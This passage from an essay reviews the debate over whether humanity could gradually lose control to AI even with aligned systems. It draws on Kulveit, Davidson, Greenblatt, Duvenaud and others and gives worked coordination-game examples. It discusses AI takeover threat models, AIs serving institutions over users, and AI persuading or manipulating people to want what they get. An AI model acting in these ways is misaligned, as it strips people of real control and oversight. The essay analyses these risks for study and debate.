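Reversing course may also become harder over time. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people need both existing skill and practice to improve, and they lose skill as they delegate to AI. They delegate more when AI is more capable than they are. While AI's capability is below the greatest possible human skill, a society can settle either into full skill without delegation or into dependence on AI. If people are fully skilled, a small amount of delegation dies out. Once AI surpasses the greatest possible human skill, a small amount of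 delegation spreads, so even a fully skilled society starts to become dependent.

People can lose a skill and still control what it is used for. Airline passengers, for example, choose their destination without knowing how to fly. But they would have a problem if they couldn't tell where the pilot was taking them, and people who no longer understood how their economy worked could be in that position.

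The wishes version needs a reason why rich people with obedient machines wouldn't get what they want. Duvenaud concedes that most people's lives will probably improve at first, as goods and services become much cheaper, and expects trouble only when something like land or energy runs short. As the machines' economy grows, a shortage can go unnoticed until quite late. Suppose machines occupy 0.01% of the Earth's land, and this share doubles each time their economy doubles. After ten doublings they occupy about 10%, which many people might tolerate, and after three more they occupy 82%.

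This part of the argument is speculative, and Duvenaud admits having no decisive argument that humans couldn't live indefinitely on a small share of the economy. AI might also change what people want. Kulveit's essay on economics compares people dealing with superhuman AI to five-year-olds dealing with their parents. Parents can often change what a child wants, sometimes by manipulation but often just by pointing out the consequences. If AI made people want whatever they were going to get, humans would still count as being in control under the wishes version.

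The steering version is the strongest of the three because it doesn't require AI systems to own property or people to become poor. Kulveit's essay gives a general reason to prefer arguments with fewer assumptions. If a forecast relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6%. The steering version still assumes that people have some ability to steer society now, which those who think humans were never in control deny. It also supports only part of the original conclusion, since people could command vast resources and still have no effect on where society was going.

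For the loss to be permanent, people would also have to miss every chance to correct it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) estimates how long they would have by modelling institutions that lose capacity as they delegate to AI:

| Scenario | Time until the loss becomes irreversible |
|---|---|
| Slow | 40–50 years |
| Middle | 15–20 years |
| Fast | 8–12 years |

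In this model, ordinary countermeasures delay the outcome by 5–10 years but don't change it. The paper treats the scenarios' agreement as evidence that a point of no return exists. But the scenarios differ only in how quickly institutions lose capacity. They don't test whether institutions would lose it at all, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### The objection that a few humans would keep power

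Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding most of the power. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human by default. Aligned AI can invest on their behalf, and governments can tax anything AI systems earn. The people with the money also decide which films, news and ideas sell.

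Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the most powerful people would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, and they would have AIs that obey them. They are few enough to negotiate, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, they have reason to keep their promises. They would also lose power gradually, so they would have time to notice. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

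Other readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong raised similar objections. One expected humans to keep control as long as AI systems rarely lied to their owners, had no strong property rights and were not caught up in a world war. A co-author replied that the restriction on AI rights would probably fail first. Even if the law never changed, competition would push people to let AI systems make decisions that nobody could properly check.

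Kulveit's main reply to Davidson is that people can keep formal power while losing real power. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Medieval kings had a large say in both under its forerunners. Owners of AI companies could similarly receive income in their name but have little say over how anyone uses it.

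One reader objected that British and French kings did not lose power gradually. Parliament had Charles I beheaded, James II was overthrown, and revolutionaries guillotined Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to these three. By analogy, AI systems would first take over some countries by force, and the rest would then surrender. That resembles an ordinary AI takeover more than the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

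The same reader thought culture had also played a part. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who opposed much of what it stood for, because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI systems might similarly persuade people to give up power. But the reader thought talent would be less scarce with advanced AI. If 1% of AI-written material argued for keeping humans in power, it might be nearly as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose the side they preferred.

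Kulveit also disputes that a few dozen people control large states and companies. He argues that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and that an institution's AI would be aligned with the institution. If a government's AI served the state, officials would gradually be reduced to approving its decisions. An AI that served the president personally would mean the government had become a dictatorship, which citizens and other officials would resist.

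Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't protect the state's citizens. Governments also have options between the two that Kulveit describes. A government could require its AI to obey the courts, follow laws passed by parliament and answer to several officials, much as civil servants do today. Kulveit's argument is stronger on the separate problem of whether those people would still understand enough to give meaningful orders.

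They also disagreed about how safe property would be. Kulveit argued that people who live on capital depend more heavily on the state to protect what they own. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. A participant answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good reason to think that ordinary owners would be vulnerable, though a weaker one to think that the people who command the police would be.

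Davidson also tried to construct a case where everybody loses power even though alignment is solved. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop offering honest ones, and eventually the companies' own managers believe the flattery. A few people still understand what is happening and use aligned AI to protect their wealth, but they own less than 1% of the total. If society votes on what to do with the resources of space, they lose the vote, because protecting their wealth doesn't give them a majority. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but didn't consider it a major threat. In this story humans own everything and cast all the votes, so it supports the steering version and not the influence version.

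### What remains once "humans" has one meaning

If "humans" means most people, Davidson and Kulveit largely agree. Davidson accepts that markets, politics and culture could gradually take power away from everyone except a small group of owners and officials, an outcome he calls power concentration. He finds this much more convincing than the claim that the small group would lose power too. They would also agree that humanity had lost joint control, because everyone else would have no part in the deals that a few dozen leaders made with each other.

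If "humans" means at least some humans, they disagree. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published a version of the argument at a machine learning conference in 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, where "humanity" could have either meaning. Sienicki and Sienicki also use "humanity". They rate human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but acknowledge that the scale doesn't specify how that influence is divided among people.

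The factual disagreement is about whether the last people to hold power would keep it. They would if their legal rights still gave them real control over their machines and they could reach lasting agreements. They might lose it if their institutions had become too complicated for them to direct, or if each had to hand over more control to keep up with the others.

The argument depends heavily on how much keeping humans in charge weakens a group. In a LessWrong discussion, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined two competing groups. One lets its AI systems do whatever makes the group more powerful, while the other also insists that its human members remain in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, the first group wins and its humans have lost control. A critic questioned why only one group would survive, and argued that keeping humans in charge might set a group back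 only once.

Suppose the careless group doubles its resources every year. If human control uses up 5% of the careful group's resources each year, that group will be 60% as large as its rival after ten years and 8% as large after fifty. If human control causes a single delay of three months, the careful group will stay at 84% of its rival's size permanently. Having people check every important decision takes resources every year, while working out how to build an AI that its owners can trust might cause only a single delay.

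## The reply that aligned AI keeps humans in control

People who own an AI they can trust could simply ask it whether they are about to lose control. This is the most natural reply to Kulveit and colleagues, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each AI does what its principal wants.
2. Principals do not want to lose control.
3. They ask their AIs what is coming and what to do about it, and they act on the answers.
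4. Humanity therefore stays in control.

The reply also needs an argument that what holds for each principal holds for humanity as a whole, because it draws a conclusion about humanity from premises about individual principals.

### Asking AI for advice

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended a version of this reply on LessWrong in early 2025. Greenblatt expects people to train AIs to give advice and to ask them how different ways of running a company or a government would turn out. If the AIs predicted that one of these would leave humans with no power, leaders would choose another. Greenblatt finds it hard to imagine that powerful people would never ask in a world that had solved single-single alignment.

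Kulveit worries that AIs will serve institutions instead of people. Greenblatt thinks the people who run an organisation would be too savvy to hand it over to an AI devoted to the organisation's mission, because they would be giving away their own power. Shareholders and board members would want AIs that were honest with them, and would vote against changes that threatened their position. If a few organisations came under the control of such AIs anyway, the rest of the world would notice and could take them to court. Even if those organisations kept everything they owned, they would have only part of the world's resources.

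Greenblatt thinks that if each powerful person protects their own position, some humans will still have most of the power, and that this requires no cooperation except on problems that people can solve only by coordinating. Greenblatt accepts that everyone's pursuit of power could, in principle, do so much damage that humans ended up with very little.

### An aligned chief executive

Greenblatt cites two comments on the 2021 essay in which Critch imagined companies automating their management until they used up the land and water that people need. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that the story describes ordinary misalignment, because the management software does not do what its owners want.

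Paul Christiano asked why a company would pursue production for its own sake if it was aligned with its shareholders. If an AI chief executive saw disaster coming, it could explain this to the board. If food and oxygen ran short, it could put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to act faster than the board could follow, because rival companies were doing the same. The AI obeys, but it makes compromises that the board dislikes and has no time to discuss. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, so the failure is in the bargaining between boards.

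This explains why the AI wouldn't discuss every decision, but not why it would never mention where the company was heading. A board could ask for a monthly forecast with almost no effort. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author raised a similar objection to Greenblatt, arguing that an organisation could not spare weeks for a human decision when AI could simulate the whole meeting in seconds. Greenblatt replied that leaders could let AI make all the decisions and still ask it for advice about their own future.

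Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because small imperfections can add up. If each decision by an AI preserves 99.99% of what its owners care about and the losses compound, 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. But this assumes that nobody corrects the losses along the way, and correcting them is the intended purpose of the advice.

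### Whose AI is it?

Kulveit asked who the "we" in Greenblatt's argument would be, and doubted that companies were even trying to align AI with its individual users. He imagined someone asking an AI whether they were on the way to losing control. The AI politely confirms it and says the solution is a massive reform of the government. It then explains that it can't help anyone destabilise a government, because it answers to government-aligned overseers, and offers mental health advice.

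The AI in this example is honest about the danger, but it puts its overseers' instructions above the user's wishes. The first premise is therefore false for this user, although it may be true for the government. The number of people who stay in control depends on how many have an AI that would help them even against the interests of its developer or the state. Some limits on this help are desirable, because an AI that helped anyone overthrow a government would also have helped Nathan Reeves.

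Good advice is also of little use to people who can't act on it. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, even if an AI adviser recommended it. They suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of rules meant to protect consumers.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit criticizes people for moving the hard part of the problem out of sight, as in a shell game. They say that the state will fix the economy if it stops serving people, and that something else will fix the state if it does the same. Leaving the problem to future AI can be another such move. The criticism is fair when nobody can say what the AI would recommend or who would carry it out. It applies less to Greenblatt, who names particular people, such as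 shareholders, and the votes they could use, although this answer covers only people who already have such votes.

### Do smarter people coordinate better?

David Duvenaud replied to Greenblatt that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not solve important collective action problems in people's favour. The problem the five towns face is one example.

Duvenaud's example is an arms race between several small states, each with its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But they might also each try to commit to a tough position first, or use strategies too exotic for anyone to have tried yet. States with less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they feared it would eventually leave them powerless.

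To illustrate the race to commit, suppose two states would save a total of 100 by disarming, but must agree how to divide the savings. If each irrevocably instructs its AI to accept no less than 60, they cannot reach a deal, because they would need 120. Both states would have been better off with diplomats who could not make such commitments.

Duvenaud is unsure how such contests would turn out and says the disagreement with Greenblatt depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

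In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy gave a reason to expect coordination problems to get easier. People with aligned but uncooperative AIs could ask those AIs to design cooperative ones. The AIs would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought there was even a small chance the others would do the same. Critch was more pessimistic and expected humanity to fail at this kind of bargaining without major new research. Christiano thought reasonably aligned AIs would have much the same trouble coordinating as people do.

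### The five towns with honest advisers

The five towns show how both Duvenaud and Kosoy could be right. Suppose each town's AI is also a perfectly honest adviser. It tells its town that all five will draw heavily and end at −2. When the town asks what to do, the AI advises it to draw heavily too, because the only town to draw lightly would end at −4. The advice is correct, but all five towns still end at −2.

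Advice alone helps if a town is mistaken about its own interests. Suppose the town believes that a heavy draw gains it 3, when the real gain is 0.5. Its share of the damage is 1, so an honest adviser will tell it to draw lightly. But correcting such mistakes doesn't remove the conflict between the towns.

The advisers will also suggest an agreement. Suppose any towns that sign must draw lightly, and the others can do as they like:

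| Towns that refuse to sign | Each town that signs gets | Each town that refuses gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| One | −1 | 2 |
| Two | −2 | 1 |

If one town refuses, the other four still gain by signing, because they get −1 instead of −2. If two refuse, the remaining three would get −2 with or without an agreement, so suppose they don't sign and all five end at −2.

An adviser that serves only its own town will see that the town does best if it alone refuses to sign. If the town can irrevocably refuse before the others decide, they will sign without it and it will get 2. But all five advisers will see this. If they must decide simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which each refuses with probability one third. For any one town, the other four then all sign (2/3)⁴ of the time, or about 20%. A town that refuses gets 2 in those cases and −2 otherwise, an average of about −1.2,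 and signing gives the same average.

In this equilibrium, 54% of the time two or more towns refuse and the agreement collapses. The average result is −1.2, even though 0 was available and every adviser was honest, loyal and clever. There are other equilibria, including one in which four towns sign and the fifth takes advantage of them.

A conditional commitment solves the problem. Each town could instruct its AI to draw lightly if the other four AIs have the same instruction, and heavily otherwise. If all five towns do this, each gets 0. If any town does not, they all draw heavily and end at −2, as they would have done anyway. The instruction therefore leaves no town worse off, so even a small chance that the others will adopt it is reason enough to adopt it, as Kosoy argued.

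The instruction must be as hard to withdraw as a refusal, because if one town refused first, the other four would be tempted to drop the condition and settle for −1 each. So AI that is better at making commitments could help or harm the towns, depending on which commitments it makes first.

The towns would also need a way to check each other's instructions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson describes how this could fail while trying to make the best case against his own view. Before one country's AI could trust a promise from another's, it might have to inspect the other AI's code and all its training data. The other country would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass secrets home, so each AI would have to be verified before it could inspect the other.

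Towns without such tools can use an inspector and a penalty for cheating, but if the inspector catches only half of all cheating, the penalty must be above 4 instead of above 2. Smarter AI could read the meters more accurately, but it could also help the towns tamper with them.

Advice alone lets each town understand the outcome, but the region can't steer it without a binding agreement. Greenblatt's exception for coordination problems is therefore large, because it covers every case in which no one can improve the outcome by acting alone.

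### When keeping control has a price

The second premise, that principals do not want to lose control, is true of most people, but they also want other things and may accept some risk of losing control to get them. The co-author who argued with Greenblatt imagined an AI telling its principal that it could build a successor that would beat all competitors but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. The AI asks whether the principal wants this, and the principal says yes.

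An AI could be honest and do what it is told, yet offer its principal a successor that has only a 90% chance of being aligned. If the principal accepts seven such offers in a row, the chance that every successor is aligned falls to 0.9⁷, or 48%. Each choice could still be sensible, because a leader who has only a 50% chance of surviving the competition without the new AI is more likely to keep control by accepting. If five rival leaders each accept one such offer, the chance that at least one of them ends up with a misaligned AI is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

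The same co-author proposed the model in which two groups compete and only the more powerful one survives. Team B loses to Team A because Team B insists that its humans stay in charge and Team A does not.

Greenblatt suggested that Team B should instead ask its AI to make the team's humans as powerful as possible in the long run. The AI could then compete in the same way as Team A's and let the humans decide later what to do with the winnings. Keeping the humans alive in the meantime would take very few resources. To make the contest less sensitive to small delays, Greenblatt had Team B start at a random time, up to three months before or after Team A. If alignment is already solved, Team B wins almost half the time.

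Greenblatt supposes that if alignment isn't solved, Team B stops for a month to work on it and succeeds half the time. Team B then wins only if the work succeeds and it started more than a month ahead. It has that lead in two cases out of six, so its chance of winning is 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six. Greenblatt considers this a problem of misaligned AI, and therefore not support for the claim that humans lose control even with aligned AI.

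The calculation still matters to the reply because it shows how much depends on the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI aligned. Another participant in the discussion with Duvenaud thought there was a less than 50% chance that the tax would be zero. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gives a reason to expect the tax to fall. Millions of AIs could work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, and each improvement would make them better at the next one.

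The humans on Team B also give up exercised control during the race and rely on reserve control afterwards. Reserve control depends on the AI obeying them once it has won, and on their understanding the situation well enough to give it useful orders.

A critic brought up the cost of human workers. Suppose one company pays $5,000 a month for a human and $5,000 for five AI workers, while another pays $10,000 for ten AI workers. If the human does about as much as one AI, the second company gets ten workers' output for the same money that buys the first company six, and investors will prefer it. The critic thought the first company would go bankrupt even if its AIs were perfectly aligned.

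Greenblatt accepted that everyone might lose their jobs quickly, but not that the owners would lose control. Feeding everyone takes only about 1% of the world's economic output, so a few humans in charge could afford to support the rest. The critic answered that maintaining today's standard of living takes far more than food. By the end, they largely agreed that most humans could lose control while some kept it. The critic also wondered whether a country that supported its people could keep up with one that did not.

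### Wanting and wanting wisely

Part of Christiano's argument is that if people end up with something terrible that an AI could have helped them avoid, the AI can't have been aligned with them. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, questioned this inference in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Byrnes was undecided about the reply as a whole, but suggested there may be a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that only satisfies people's preferences will not create wisdom for them if they lack it.

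Suppose the mayor of one of the five towns wants the water to last but also hates bad news, and has told the AI not to bring up forecasts in meetings. The AI obeys, and the source runs low. The mayor is unhappy with the result, but the AI followed one of the mayor's real wishes over another. When a person's wishes conflict, no AI can satisfy all of them, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the AI was misaligned.

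Even a truthful adviser has to choose what to mention first. The mayor may decide to keep pumping if it opens with the jobs that depend on extra water, or to look for an agreement if it opens with the falling water level. Byrnes concludes that when there are trade-offs, people's preferences are partly undefined and open to manipulation.

A developer could design the AI to give more weight to the wishes that people would endorse after thinking carefully. This would add wisdom, but that wisdom would come from the developer's view of which wishes deserve priority. In Byrnes's view, users would no longer really be in control because such an AI would change them on purpose. The developers would also have to get the design right the first time. Byrnes also considered the opposite view, that this argument exaggerates the loss of control and that developers could find other ways to make the system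 safe.

Consent removes part of the problem. If the mayor asks the AI to report bad news even when it is unwelcome, the AI is following the mayor's own decision about how to be advised. People make similar arrangements with doctors and coaches. But people have to be wise enough to ask for this, and those who need it most may be the least likely to want it.

Kulveit also has a doubt about helping people reflect. Kulveit thinks someone who works through conflicting values with an AI could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad, but adds that today's AIs sometimes handle such conflicts surprisingly sensibly.

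Another participant defended the reply by extending Christiano's argument about strategy-stealing, saying that people who ignore good advice will lose influence but those who follow it can keep theirs. If only 1% of people listened, humans' influence might fall to a hundredth of what it would otherwise have been and stay there, which the participant regarded as a large but one-time loss. The 99% who didn't listen would lose all their influence, so this defence supports the claim that some humans stay in control, but not the claim that most do.

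### Handing decisions to aligned AI

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people can stay in control without continuing to make the decisions themselves. He says aligned AI would be more competent and better motivated than people, and that handing decisions to it could "increase our effective control of the situation". He compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Kulveit replied that if government AIs serve the state itself, humans "will just rubber-stamp" what the AIs decide.

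These claims use different senses of control. Suppose a minister wants to halve deaths from flooding. The minister's own plan has a 30% chance of success, and the AI's has 90%. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the minister gains control by using the AI's plan, because it is more likely to achieve the minister's goal. If the minister decided to protect farmland instead, the AI would change the plan. Davidson's claim is therefore true if control means steering, as long as people set the goals and the AI adapts when they change them.

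Kulveit's claim is about exercised control and authorship. An official who has to approve 2,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, too little to judge most of them. If the AI always accepts a refusal, the official has some reserve control, but only over decisions that look wrong at a glance, and the decisions are otherwise the AI's.

Both claims could be true of the same government. Its ministers might get more of what they want than any ministers before them, while its officials approve thousands of documents they don't understand. The dispute becomes factual when the AI also chooses the goals. If the AI decides how many flood deaths are acceptable and the minister approves the figure in 14 seconds, Davidson's claim is true only if the figure would have been different if people had wanted something else.

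How the AI helps also matters. A LessWrong reader who thought that aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment was imagining an AI that acts as an extension of its user. The reader compared it to prosthetic legs, which let people walk by themselves, rather than a sedan chair, in which other people carry them. A person walking on prosthetic legs controls the walk, while a passenger in a sedan chair can choose the destination but may lose track of the route.

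Competition could favour leaving decisions to AI systems if they are faster than people, and people may prefer to do so anyway. Davidson would consider this a good trade whenever the AI systems are trustworthy. People who value making decisions themselves could disagree, even if the AI systems always achieved the outcomes they wanted.

### The version that survives

The reply is most convincing for people who are already powerful. If they have AIs that answer to them personally, they can probably keep control of what they already own or command. Each can ask their AI what would weaken their position, and could avoid many of the threats it identified without anyone else's help. For example, they could reject a plan to let an AI run their company without answering to them.

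This version assumes that alignment takes few resources, or takes them only once, so that careful owners don't fall steadily behind careless ones. The AIs must put their owners' interests ahead of those of developers and institutions, and tell owners things they don't want to hear. The owners must care enough about the long run to act on what they are told. Where one owner's caution would only give a rival an advantage, owners must also be able to make agreements they can check and enforce.

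None of this keeps humanity in control if "humanity" means most people. They would need AIs equally loyal to them, as well as votes, property or some other power to act on the AIs' advice. Duvenaud illustrates the danger with monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have sincere human representatives, and some even own index funds. But other people and companies in the city care only about their own growth, and the representatives can't always earn as much as those with no monkeys to look after. The price of land rises until the monkeys have to sell the forest, and then they spend the proceeds on rent.
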